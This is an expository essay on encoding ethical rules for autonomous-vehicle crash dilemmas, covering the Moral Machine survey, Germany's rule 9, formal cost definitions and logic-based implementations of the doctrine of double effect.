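In the typed language of the crash specification, one line makes childhood available:

```
tff(child_type, type, child: individual > $o ).
```

The line that declares `child` lets any axiom use that predicate, including one that somebody adds years later for another purpose. The declaration doesn't itself give children priority, but without it a type checker rejects `child(X)`, so no axiom can give them priority.

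Other rule languages have the same structure. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) uses one in which the rule writer first declares events and measures, such as a patient's request or the current level of risk, and then writes rules of the form "when this happens, do that", with exceptions that begin with "unless". A program searches the rules for conflicts. In the paper's health-monitoring example, one rule requires the system to notify a caregiver when the risk is high, and another blocks the notification because the patient has asked for privacy. A checker like this could find the clash between "protect children first" and "treat all ages alike", but it would not flag either rule alone.

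Leaving out a category does not always stop a rule from picking out the people in it. Suppose an author omits `child` but declares `age`, because injuries depend on age. A rule can then pick out children with `$less(age(X),18)`. If she omits `age` as well but declares `height`, a later author can still use height to pick out most young children.

She could instead keep the categories and require the rule to rank the options the same way in any two crashes that differ only in the victims' ages. This excludes rules that use `child` or `age` directly. A rule that uses height still passes, because two crashes that differ only in age have victims of the same height. Somebody therefore has to check what each declared attribute could stand in for.

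### Age and years of life

The best argument for letting a rule mention age is that everyone who lives long enough is every age in turn. A rule that favors children over adults favors each person early in life and disfavors the same person later, unlike a rule that favors one sex or race. Children have also had the least life so far. But an adult who wants to go on living loses everything she has left if she dies, and it is hard to see why her claim to it should weaken with each birthday. The first argument also has a problem with timing, because someone who is sixty when the rule comes into force is disfavored without ever having benefited.

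An author who thinks a child's death is worse because the child loses more could count the lost years directly. If eᵢ is the number of years that person i could still expect to live, the rule minimizes

L(x) = the sum of eᵢ over everyone who dies under option x.

Suppose Ann, Bea and Cass are 40, 50 and 60 and can expect another 42, 33 and 24 years, or 99 in total. Dee is 35 and Eve is 8, and they can expect 47 and 74 years, or 121 in total. The rule favors going straight, although that kills one more person. If all three pedestrians were 30 and could expect 52 years each, going straight would take 156 years of life and the rule would favor swerving. Unlike a priority for children, this rule doesn't treat people aged 17 and 18 very differently.

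But life expectancy also depends on sex, income and illness. An author who uses the best available estimates will rank a rich pedestrian above a poor one of the same age, even though her rule doesn't mention money. She can avoid this by using one table of averages for everybody, but then she has decided that some accurate information is unfair to use.

The bioethicist John Harris rejects the whole approach. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (2025) describes his view as being that lives should have equal value to the degree that their owners equally want to go on living. A defender of counting years can ask whether Harris would toss a coin between saving one person for a week and another for fifty years. Many people would find that hard to accept but could still agree with him when the difference is ten years. Neither an equal count of lives nor a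 simple sum of years expresses that combination of judgments.

### Role, lawfulness and status

Dee chose to travel in the car and benefits from the journey, while Ann, Bea and Cass were only crossing the road. It seems fair that people who create a risk for their own benefit should bear any resulting harm, which favors swerving. The argument is weaker for Eve, who probably had no say in how she travelled, and weaker overall if the pedestrians ride in such cars on other days.

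There is also a practical objection to rules that put passengers last. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a passenger probably expects her car to be partial to her and her family. If people refuse to buy cars that follow such a rule, and those cars would have prevented many ordinary crashes, the rule could cause more deaths than it prevents.

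Lawfulness is easy to confuse with a person's role in the crash. A pedestrian who runs out against a red light has helped create the danger and could have avoided it, so it seems unfair to spare her at the expense of someone who waited. This argument is about responsibility for the risk, so it doesn't apply to offences unrelated to the crash. Even where it applies, death is far out of proportion to jaywalking, and the car can't detect whether she was running after a toddler.

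Evans and colleagues discuss a case of Goodall's in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet does less harm, but it gives other riders a reason not to wear one. Hitting the other rider looks like a punishment for breaking the rules. Evans and colleagues suggest that it might be wise to leave helmets out of the decision, although they clearly affect the risk of injury. A designer can therefore have a good reason to exclude a fact even when it would improve the car's predictions.

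The strongest argument for letting a rule mention social status is that other people may depend on the victim. If a surgeon dies, some of her patients may die too. But then the rule should count those expected deaths. The category "surgeon" is a poor substitute for them, because it includes retired surgeons and excludes a man who is the only carer for a disabled child. A car could use facts about who depends on a pedestrian only if it could identify every pedestrian it passed, which would itself be a serious harm. The argument also gives no reason to rank an executive above a homeless person, which a rule about status would allow.

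### What the Moral Machine experiment measured

Awad and colleagues tried to find out which of these features the public would use. Through a website in ten languages, they collected almost 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine things: humans or pets, staying on course or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more or fewer lives, men or women, young or old, legal or illegal crossing, fitter or less fit people, and higher or lower social status. Because several of these varied at once, they used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each feature separately.

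The result for each feature is a difference in the probability of being spared, averaged over everything else. For age it was 0.49, so young characters were spared 49 percentage points more often than old ones. When characters appeared alone, visitors were 15 points more likely to spare a girl than an adult. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and for keeping the car on course were weak.

These numbers are not weights for a rule. If every scenario had set young people against old ones, a difference of 49 points would mean that the young survived about three times in four. That could happen because nearly everyone slightly preferred the young, or because half the visitors always spared the young and the other half chose at random. In neither case does the difference determine how many adults a child is worth, which the weight c in a weighted sum must express.

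Awad and colleagues also grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were, and found three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, along with France and some territories with French influence.

The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women and fit people. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of illegal crossing, and those in more unequal countries distinguished more between people of high and low status. Age, sex, education, income, politics and religion mattered less, and none of them reversed any of the preferences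 among the 492,921 people who answered questions about themselves.

Awad and colleagues propose the three strongest preferences (for humans, more lives and the young) as building blocks for a discussion of machine ethics. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* objects that the order changes by region. In the Eastern cluster, the preference for the lawful was stronger than that for the young, and in the Southern cluster, the preference for high status was nearly as strong as that for the young. An author who picks the three strongest preferences worldwide is therefore relying partly on which countries' residents happened to visit the site. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the visitors were self-selected. The scenarios also assumed that a car can recognize a child with certainty.

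### From a survey to a rule

Harris attacked the experiment in "The Immoral Machine". In the abstract, which *Infernal Engines* (2019) quotes, he accuses the researchers of "breathtakingly reckless" assumptions about both vehicles and morality. He finds it bizarre to think that the goal is to discover public morality and then program cars to match. He objects that even if a survey shows what people would prefer to see happen, that doesn't make it right for a car to do it.

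He is right about the gap, but Awad and colleagues claim less than he suggests. They write that public preferences shouldn't necessarily be the main authority on policy. They also write that policymakers who give children no special status should be ready to explain why, because there will be a backlash when a car sacrifices children. Someone can accept that advice even if they reject every preference in the data.

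The objection applies better to people who want to take numbers from the survey. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* describes turning the observed choices into comparative costs as the first step towards a model that can make such decisions ethically. *How does the method change what we measure?* argues more cautiously that such surveys can supply initial values for formal models but are not a blueprint for cars. Even an initial value affects who dies until somebody replaces it, so it needs a moral defense as much as a final one does.

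Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, question whether the Moral Machine survey measured people's preferences at all. Visitors to the site had to save one group or the other, and could not answer that a car should ignore sex or age. Bigman and Gray asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one feature at a time. About half had to choose between the groups, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and they overwhelmingly did. On the choice between men and women, 87.7 per cent of those forced to choose saved the women, while 97.9 per cent of those offered equal treatment preferred it.

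The third option may have been more popular because its wording didn't mention killing. In a second study, with 843 people, that option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7), but 53.1 per cent wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. In a third study, 89.9 per cent of 993 people preferred a car that considered only facts about the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered age, gender and status.

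In their reply, Awad and colleagues note that the less flattering wording lowered support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. They suggest that an option to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have been just as accurate and much less popular. They also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who, after making their choices, set a slider for each of the nine features. The middle position meant the feature shouldn't matter. The most common position was the middle for gender and fitness, but most people favored the young and the lawful.

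The sliders are good but imperfect evidence, because each started at a position the site had estimated from the visitor's own forced choices. That starting position may have influenced where people left the slider, although the results were similar for people who moved it. The methods' results agree that cars should ignore gender and fitness and should save more people rather than fewer. They differ on age, and for lawfulness they depend on the wording.

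Even unanimous answers wouldn't settle which categories a rule may mention. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the site forced people to choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but nobody should conclude from them that the public wants racist cars. The argument also supports Harris, because such a rule would be wrong even if the public wanted it.

### Weights that nobody wrote down

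Letting a program learn from human decisions, instead of writing categories into a rule, doesn't avoid the judgement about which categories should count. In the Moral Machine data, visitors tended to spare people of high status when choosing between crashes, but when they used sliders to show how much status should matter, they wanted it to make no difference. A program trained on the choices would therefore learn a preference that the visitors themselves reject, even though none of its code would mention status.

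Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) give a simpler example in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*. They imagine a coffee machine that decides for itself whom to serve and turns out to serve young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or gender, but its behavior is still discriminatory.

Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, raise the same issue if someone asks them to choose. Even if no programmer gave the model a weight for children, a tester can estimate one by presenting the same crash many times and changing one detail. If the model sends the car straight when Eve is a passenger but swerves when an adult takes her place, the difference is due to age. If it protects one child over three adults but not over four, it is treating a child as worth between three and four adults, at least in that wording. The tester should also swap the order of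 the options, in case the model favors whichever comes first.

Developers could train the model until such changes made no difference, but they would then be adopting a rule of equal treatment through training instead of an axiom. They could also train it to refuse to choose. A car with failed brakes would then keep going straight, so somebody would still have decided the outcome.

### Germany's rule 9 and section 1e

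In 2017, the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published what Awad and colleagues called the only official guidelines so far for such choices. Its rule 7 puts human life above animal life, so the two dogs can't outweigh a person. Rule 9 deals with choices between people, and has four parts:

1. In unavoidable accidents, it prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)".
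2. It prohibits offsetting victims against one another.
3. It allows that general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable.
4. People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act, in force since 2021, turned part of this into law. A vehicle with an autonomous driving function needs an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If harm to one of several legally protected interests is unavoidable, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If every alternative endangers human lives, the system must not weight those lives further by personal features. The section omits the ban on offsetting and the protection of people who aren't involved.

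Under both texts, Eve's age can't count in her favor. But the second and third parts of rule 9 pull in different directions, and an author can formalize them in at least three ways. On one reading, "offsetting" means treating some victims as worth more than others. Counting them equally is then fine:

```
tff(fewest_deaths, axiom,
    ! [X: option,Y: option] :
      ( better(X,Y)
    <=> $less(human_deaths(X),human_deaths(Y)) ) ).
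```

This favors swerving. On a stricter reading, killing Dee and Eve to save three other people is exactly what the rule forbids, however equally the car counts them. One option is then better than another only if it saves somebody and kills nobody who would otherwise live:

```
tff(no_offsetting, axiom,
    ! [X: option,Y: option] :
      ( better(X,Y)
    <=> ( ! [I: individual] :
            ( ( human(I) & dies(I,X) ) => dies(I,Y) )
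        & ? [I: individual] :
            ( human(I) & dies(I,Y) & ~ dies(I,X) ) ) ) ).
```

The question mark means "there is". This axiom ranks neither option above the other in the crash case, because each option kills people whom the other would spare. The two axioms can't be used in the same file, because a prover would derive from the first that swerving is better than going straight and from the second that it isn't.

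A third reading emphasizes the word "general". The author compares policies for a whole fleet, before any particular crash, and picks the policy that leads to the fewest injuries overall. If nₖ is the expected number of crashes of kind k, and h(π,k) is the number of people harmed in each one under policy π, the fleet follows the policy that minimizes

n₁h(π,1) + n₂h(π,2) + … + nₘh(π,m).

Suppose a fleet can expect ten crashes like this one, in which swerving leads to one fewer death, and thirty in which it leads to one more because the car enters oncoming traffic. The fleet would then kill twenty more people if its cars always swerved than if they always braked and stayed in lane, so the car stays in lane and kills Ann, Bea and Cass. Such a policy might be popular. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports a survey in which people preferred an emergency stop in the lane as the default,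 whether or not it produced the best result in the situation at hand.

| Reading of rule 9 | Crash case |
|---|---|
| Count all human victims equally | Swerve |
| Never trade one victim for another | No verdict |
| Follow the best general policy | Straight, with the numbers above |

The equal count makes the ban on offsetting almost redundant, because the first part of the rule already forbids distinctions between people. The strict reading makes the third part almost redundant, because nobody needs special permission to save a person at no one's expense. Under the reading about policies, no part is redundant, and Taurek's defense of the Coast Guard captain can be used to support it. But a policy can be as specific as "swerve if there are three pedestrians and two passengers", and a policy made of such clauses would give the same result as the equal count. The rule's author therefore also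 has to limit which facts a general policy can mention, which again means deciding which categories to allow.

The fourth part of rule 9 adds another choice, which is whether pedestrians count as "not involved" in creating the risks of traffic. If they do, the car may not sacrifice Ann, Bea and Cass to save its passengers, and it should swerve. But if everyone on the road is involved, this part protects only people such as those on the pavement. Evans and colleagues use the example of people on the pavement when they propose that a car should never mount the pavement to escape a dilemma.

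Predicting injuries makes even the ban on personal features hard to apply. Suppose a car must hit one of two pedestrians, and estimates that the impact would kill the 70-year-old with probability 0.8 and the 30-year-old with probability 0.4. If it minimizes expected deaths, it hits the younger person. Each death has the same weight, but the choice depends on the pedestrians' ages. This seems to break a ban on "any distinction". It is easier to reconcile with section 1e, which forbids weighting lives by personal features and also requires the system to reduce harm.

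### The cost of an action, for one car or several

*Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2021) formalizes the German rule that puts human life above property. It defines the cost of an action as the number of people the action is guaranteed to kill, minus the smallest number that any available action is guaranteed to kill. If four actions are guaranteed to kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, their costs are 0, 4, 0 and 2, and the rule requires an action with a cost of 0. In the crash case, going straight has a cost of 1 and swerving has a cost of 0, so the car swerves.

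This definition goes beyond the rule it started from, because someone can put any human life above any amount of property without having a view on whether five deaths are better than seven. The definition counts each death equally, and rule 9 leaves open whether a car may count deaths that way.

The same definition can express a very different policy. In 2016, Christoph von Hugo, a manager at Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* that if a car can be sure of saving only one person, it should "save the one in the car". Naumov and Yew formalize this by counting only deaths inside the vehicle and requiring a cost of 0. Going straight now has a cost of 0 and swerving has a cost of 2, so the car goes straight, however many pedestrians are in front of it. Naumov and Yew add that Mercedes later retracted the policy, saying that German law doesn't permit a decision in favor of one person and so against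 another. That statement is close to the strict reading of rule 9, and it also leaves open what a car with failed brakes should do.

Policies like von Hugo's become stranger when several cars follow them. In Naumov and Yew's example, four pedestrians are stranded on a four-lane highway. Cars A and B are heading towards them from opposite directions and can't stop. Each car can pull left, go straight, or pull right into a bus. The table lists whether the pedestrians die or which vehicle's occupants do. When a bus is listed, only some of its passengers die.

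| | B pulls left | B goes straight | B pulls right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A pulls left** | Pedestrians | Cars A and B | Car B and its bus |
| **A goes straight** | Cars A and B | Pedestrians | Car B and its bus |
| **A pulls right** | Car A and its bus | Car A and its bus | Both cars and both buses |

Naumov and Yew define a dilemma for a group of cars as a set of outcomes such that every joint choice guarantees one of them, and no smaller set has this property. Without limits, the two cars together face a dilemma between four outcomes: the pedestrians die, the cars collide, A hits its bus, or B hits its bus.

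Suppose both cars follow von Hugo's policy. Neither may pull right, because that is guaranteed to kill its own passengers. Pulling left and going straight both score 0, because whether they kill the passengers depends on the other car. So A can go straight while B pulls left, both obeying the policy, and they collide head-on, killing all the passengers the policy was meant to protect.

The manufacturer could apply the policy to the two cars jointly. The cars would then have to either go straight together or pull left together, and the pedestrians would die. But in another crash, a joint policy might sacrifice one passenger in one Mercedes to save two in another. Naumov and Yew think such a sacrifice contradicts von Hugo's promise to put the person in the car first, so they apply the policy to each car separately.

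The problem comes partly from the word "guaranteed". An action that is 99 per cent likely to kill the passengers has a cost of zero under this definition. A cost based on expected deaths would avoid that, but each car would then need a probability for each action the other might take.

Their definition of a dilemma also has an odd consequence for people who want to obey a ban on choosing between victims. Suppose an agent can kill Alice, kill Bob, or take a third action that kills one of them unpredictably. On this definition the agent faces no dilemma, since the third action avoids choosing who dies. A car could avoid choosing in the same way by tossing a coin. It would then make no distinction by personal features, but it would also ignore the difference between one victim and fifty.

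### Ranking road users openly

Ethical Valence Theory assumes that a car will rank people and is meant to make the ranking explicit. In the version that Evans and colleagues published in 2020, everyone affected has a claim to safety, which is stronger the more severely a collision would injure them. Each person also has a valence, an additional priority that depends on categories the car's designers select. A moral profile then combines claims and valences into a decision.

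Separating claims from valences helps show why a category is in the rule. Age can affect a claim, because elderly people are more likely to die in a collision. It can also affect a valence, when a society gives more importance to the young or the old. Evans and colleagues recognize that rule 9 seems to exclude nearly every category except types of road user, such as cyclists and pedestrians. They think a ranking by vulnerability may satisfy it. That depends on what makes someone vulnerable, since being on a bicycle isn't a personal feature, but having brittle bones is part of a person's physical constitution.

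They describe two possible profiles. A "risk-averse altruist" car protects whoever has the highest valence, unless the risk to its passenger is severe. A "threshold egoist" car protects its passenger, unless the risk to someone with a higher valence is severe. Suppose pedestrians have a higher valence than passengers, and each car protects the other group when that risk is severe. In the crash case every risk is severe, so the altruist car goes straight and kills the pedestrians, while the egoist car swerves and kills its own passengers. In the worst crashes, a buyer who chose a profile by its name would get the opposite of what she expected.

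In their later paper, Evans and colleagues turn valences into numbers. One of their decision rules minimizes the sum of expected harms, each weighted by the person's valence. Another resembles maximin, with the added goal of keeping everyone else's expected harm below a danger threshold. A third also penalizes unequal distributions of harm. The weighted sum fits badly with the 2020 version, which adopted a restriction against adding different people's claims together. The theory is therefore better understood as a format in which designers can state many different rules than as a single rule for crashes.

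Evans and colleagues want valences to reflect factors such as vulnerability, fairness and liability, rather than people's popularity, which they think the Moral Machine arguably measured. But they also want valences to follow public expectations, and the formula doesn't show whether a weight of 3 came from a theory of fairness or an opinion poll. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes "hybrid" methods that combine ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement, which could filter out some prejudices. The experts would still need to record their reason for each weight. Otherwise, a regulator who saw a weight of 3 for small children couldn't tell whether the designers meant that children are easily injured or that their lives matter more.

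## Rules about how deaths are caused

The rules so far depend on who would die and how many, but many people think it also matters how the deaths are caused. Philosophers often test this with two trolley cases. In the switch case, someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, there is no switch, but a heavy man stands on a bridge over the track. If someone pushes him off, the trolley will kill him and stop before it reaches the five. Most people think it is permissible to divert the trolley but not to push the man.

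No rule that depends only on casualty counts can agree with both judgements. Suppose R(m, n) is a rule's verdict on an act that leads to m deaths when doing nothing would lead to n. Both acts have m = 1 and n = 5, so both get the verdict R(1, 5). A different weight or order of priority may change that verdict, but it will do so for both acts. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier's *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas* applies three ethical frameworks to the two cases, and the one that considers only consequences approves both acts.

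A rule cannot always separate permissible from impermissible cases by adding a category such as people on bridges. *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, by Pereira and Saptawijaya, describes two cases that show this. In both, a man is standing on a footbridge and someone nearby can throw a switch. In one, the switch drops the man onto the track and his body stops the trolley. In the other, it brings down the whole footbridge, which stops the trolley and kills the man. The victim, his position, the death toll and the agent's movement are the same. Yet in research by John Mikhail, cited in the paper, people judged it impermissible to drop the man but permissible to collapse the bridge. The relevant difference seems to be that the rescue in the first case depends on the man's body stopping the trolley.

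### Double effect as a formula

The principle of double effect is the usual explanation of these judgements. It comes from Catholic theology, and Philippa Foot discussed it in the 1967 paper on abortion that introduced the trolley problem. Berreby and colleagues list four conditions that an act with both a good and a bad effect must meet to be permissible. The act itself must be good or neutral, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, the agent must intend only the good effect, and the good effect must be at least as great as the bad one.

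To express the principle of double effect, a logic needs to separate actions from their results, represent causal links between events, and record what the agent intends. It can then define a means as a harm that helps to cause the good result. *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (Bentzen, 2016) combines these elements into a formula that is true exactly when an action is permissible. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) include the principle in HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), a software library that they tried out on a robot called IMMANUEL. HERA also implements utilitarianism, a rule against doing harm and a Pareto principle, and a robot can hesitate and ask a human when these disagree. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) describes HERA's core as a model checker that evaluates such formulas in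 a causal model of the situation.

Dennis and Fisher give the definitions in full for their own reimplementation. A model has true-or-false variables for actions, background facts and consequences. Each consequence has one mechanism, which fixes when it is true, and the mechanisms may not run in a circle. Every variable has a utility, and a separate list records which consequences each action is intended to bring about. The trolley cases can be modelled like this:

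```
Switch case                  Footbridge case
diverted  := switch          man_killed := push
one_dies  := diverted        stopped    := man_killed
five_live := diverted        five_live  := stopped
```

The variable `man_killed` stands for the trolley hitting and killing the man. Suppose `five_live` has a utility of 5, each death −1, and everything else 0. In both cases the only intended consequence is `five_live`.

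HERA tests for causation with a but-for test. One thing causes another if both are true and the second would be false if the first were false. To check whether a consequence causes something else, the program deletes its mechanism, sets the consequence to false and recalculates the rest. If `man_killed` is false, the trolley doesn't stop and the five don't live, so the man's death causes the rescue. If `one_dies` is false but the switch is still thrown, the trolley is still diverted and the five still live, so the death on the side track causes nothing good.

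The five conditions give these results:

| Condition | Throwing the switch | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action's own utility isn't negative | Met (0) | Met (0) |
| 2. No intended consequence has negative utility | Met | Met |
| 3. Some intended consequence has positive utility | Met (5) | Met (5) |
| 4. No bad consequence causes a good one | Met | Broken: `man_killed` causes `five_live` |
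| 5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than 0 | Met (5 − 1 = 4) | Met (5 − 1 = 4) |

Pushing the man therefore fails only condition 4. On other authors' views, it would fail more conditions. Bonnemains and colleagues classify pushing him as bad in itself, which would break condition 1, whereas Berreby and colleagues think that pushing, unlike stealing or lying, isn't wrong in itself. Someone who thinks people intend the means they choose would also list `man_killed` as intended, which breaks condition 2.

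Dennis and Fisher's formula for condition 4 is stricter than the English wording. It allows a bad consequence to cause only other bad consequences, so a bad consequence that causes even a neutral one violates the condition. If an author added a newspaper report of the death on the side track as a consequence with a utility of 0, throwing the switch would become impermissible.

Doing nothing isn't permissible under these conditions either, because it has no good intended consequence. Bonnemains and colleagues get a similar result in the footbridge case, where their version of double effect rules out both pushing the man and doing nothing.

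### Where the number of deaths enters

Conditions 1 to 4 depend only on whether utilities are positive, negative or zero. The number of deaths matters only in condition 5, and only through the utilities an author picks. If saving the five is worth v and the death on the side track costs w, throwing the switch is permissible exactly when v is greater than w. An author who thinks killing one person is as bad as letting five die would set both to 5, so the total would be 0 and throwing the switch would be impermissible.

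An author can also set the scale wrongly by accident. If she is used to minimizing deaths, she might give each death −1 and survival 0. Throwing the switch then fails condition 3, because no intended consequence is positive, and condition 5, because the total is −1. The sum includes only what happens, so it leaves out the five deaths that the switch prevents. She has to enter the survival of the five as a benefit, and make it larger for five people than for one. If she treats "the five live" as a single good worth 1, the total is 0 and throwing the switch still fails.

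Condition 5 compares an action's effects with zero rather than with the effects of other actions. If the switch had a third setting that sent the trolley down an empty track, diverting it towards four people would still pass, since 5 − 4 = 1. The conditions determine only whether an action is permissible, so the machine needs a separate rule for choosing among permissible actions to avoid killing four people for no reason.

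The crash case has the same structure as the switch case. The deaths of Dee and Eve don't help to save the pedestrians, who would be just as safe if the passengers survived the swerve. If each human life saved counts as 1, each human death as −1 and each dog's death as −d, the total for swerving is 3 − 2 − 2d. Swerving is permissible if d is less than a half, which is the same threshold as in the weighted sum that treats adults and children equally. Double effect doesn't change the count here, because nobody's death is a means of saving the pedestrians.

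Bentzen wouldn't apply the principle of double effect to an ordinary car in any case. In *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, a 2016 conference abstract, he argues that different principles suit different contexts. He reserves double effect for military robots and for disasters where many lives may be at stake. For most civilian robots, including autonomous vehicles, he recommends actions that make things better for most of the people involved and worse for no one. That principle can't justify swerving, since swerving makes things worse for Dee and Eve.

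### Describing the same push differently

The verdict on pushing the man depends on `man_killed`, which combines two events. The trolley hits him, and he dies. An author could just as well separate them:

```
man_hit   := push
man_dies  := man_hit
stopped   := man_hit
five_live := stopped
```

This description is arguably more accurate, since the man's body stops the trolley, not his death. But if only `man_dies` has negative utility, pushing him meets all five conditions. If `man_hit` is true and `man_dies` is false, the trolley still stops and the five still live, so the death now counts as a side effect, even though only the description of the event has changed.

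Suppose the author also lists `man_hit` as intended, since hitting the man is how the plan works. `man_hit` has a utility of exactly zero. Dennis and Fisher's wording of condition 2 requires intended consequences to have a utility of at least zero, but their formula requires more than zero. Whether a machine may push the man then depends on whether the programmer implemented the wording or the formula.

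The natural repair is to give `man_hit` negative utility too, because being hit by a trolley is bad for the man apart from his death. This restores the ban on pushing him. However, whoever writes the model has to know in advance which step to mark as bad, so the formula can't be used to work out what is wrong with pushing the man from a neutral description of the act. Dennis and Fisher found the same sensitivity to the modeller's choices in a smart home that failed to evacuate its residents from a fire. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) makes the related criticism that a human has to build HERA's causal models beforehand and the machine can't revise them when its circumstances change.

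Berreby and colleagues illustrate a further weakness of but-for tests with the example of Suzy, who breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw another. If she hadn't thrown hers, Billy would have thrown his, and the bottle would have broken anyway. On a but-for test, Suzy's throw didn't cause the damage, although she is obviously responsible for it.

In a similar example, the five conditions forbid pushing one man but permit the worse act of pushing two. Suppose two heavy men are on the footbridge, either of whom could stop the trolley alone, and the agent can push both at once. If we set either man's death to false, the other still stops the trolley, so neither death counts as a cause of the rescue. The total utility is still positive, at 5 − 2 = 3, so pushing both is permissible. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under* (Lindner and Möllney) discusses such overdetermination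 as a difficulty for a version of HERA that gives reasons for its verdicts. An author who foresaw this example could block it with an extra variable for "at least one man is killed".

### Where the causes and intentions come from

HERA calculates causes, but its user supplies the mechanisms and the list of intentions. Three other encodings of double effect differ from HERA in what the author supplies and what the program calculates.

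Pereira and Saptawijaya leave most of it to the author. Their system, ACORDA, treats each possible decision as a hypothesis and works out what would follow from it. One constraint then removes every decision that involves intentional killing, and a preference rule picks the decision with fewer deaths from those that remain. The program for the footbridge case contains this clause:

```
end(save_men,i_kill(N)) <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
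```

The label `i_kill` marks an intentional killing and `ni_kill` an unintentional one. Berreby and colleagues object that the programmer has built the moral answer into the description, and that each new case needs a new program. This is clearly true of the switch case, where the programmer simply attaches `ni_kill` to the outcome. The objection is a little unfair to the other five basic cases, which all use almost the same clause. That clause amounts to a small theory, applicable only to trolleys, that a killing is intentional when a human body stops or slows the trolley. The theory also avoids the problem about hitting and dying, because it depends on who stops the trolley and not on whether his death does.

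Pereira and Saptawijaya ran the program on six cases and some variants, and its decisions matched the common judgements. When there was a rock on the footbridge as well as a man, the program pushed the rock. In one case the side track loops back to the main track, so the trolley would return and kill the five if a man on the loop didn't stop it. Double effect forbids diverting the trolley there, because the man's body is the means of stopping it. They also tried Frances Kamm's principle of triple effect, which distinguishes acting *in order to* hit the man from acting *because* the trolley will hit him. This principle permits diverting the trolley towards a man who is already on the loop, but not shoving a man onto an empty loop. To switch principles, they changed which label counts as intentional killing.

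Berreby and colleagues wanted to describe the world without ethics, so they put the ethical rules in a separate layer. They describe the world in the event calculus, a logic of how events change facts over time, written as an answer set program. Each event has preconditions and effects. For example, a crash requires the train and a group of people to be on the same section of track, and it stops the train and kills the people. In the ethical layer, an event is undesirable if it takes away a right, such as a right to life, and an act is impermissible if it brings about one undesirable event that prevents another.

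Because the five people are saved by something not happening, the program needs a definition of prevention as well as causation. Roughly, one event prevents another if it removes a precondition in the chain leading to the other, the remaining preconditions hold, and the other event never occurs. In the footbridge case, the crash that kills the man prevents the crash that would have killed the five. Two men pushed together would form a single group and cause a single crash, so pushing them would still be impermissible.

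The program has no separate condition for intentions, because Berreby and colleagues hold that using an event as a means is equivalent to intending it. The program therefore doesn't need a hand-written list of intentions, but it can't represent someone who wants a harm that serves no further purpose, such as a person who diverts the trolley because he hates the man on the side track.

They put the switch and the footbridge in a single scenario and required the agent to choose one of the two acts. The solver's only solution was to throw the switch. With the ban on impermissible acts turned off, it also returned the push, labelled impermissible. Doing nothing was not an option in the scenario, so the result shows that throwing the switch is permissible and pushing isn't, but not what the agent should do when only the push is available.

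In the printed solution for the switch, the train is in two places at time 1. At time 0 the switch moves it to the side track, but it also runs ahead on the main track. The train on the main track then disappears, because the program allows only one automatic event at a time and the run along the side track takes precedence. The program still reaches the expected verdict.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, also start from the event calculus, but add operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation. They argue that expressing these in ordinary first-order logic can lead to contradictions. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If knowing is an ordinary predicate, "Moe" can replace "the owner of the knife", and it follows that the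 detective both knows and doesn't know that Moe is the killer. Intentions raise the same problem, because someone can intend to push the heaviest object on the bridge without realizing that the object is a man.

In this system the prover derives the agent's intention to save the two people on the track if the agent knows it is in the trolley situation, ought to save them, and believes that it ought to. The obligation itself is still a hand-written axiom. The conditions are otherwise close to HERA's, except that the net utility must exceed a positive threshold. The paper leaves for future work a further condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances.

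They test whether a harm is a means to a good effect by deleting everything involving the victim from the description, rather than deleting individual events. The harm is a means if the good effect then disappears. If we delete the man on the side track, the trolley still turns and the two people still live. If we delete the man on the bridge, nothing stops the trolley. This test gives the right answer whether the description mentions the man being hit, dying or both.

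But deleting a person can also remove the effects of what he did before his death. Suppose the man on the side track had earlier repaired the switch. Without him the switch wouldn't work and the people on the main track would die, so his death counts as a means to saving them, although it does nothing to help them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the definition is "far from perfect". Their formula also mistakenly keeps the statements that mention the victim and drops all the others, the reverse of what their explanation describes. The software presumably follows the explanation, since their results agree with it.

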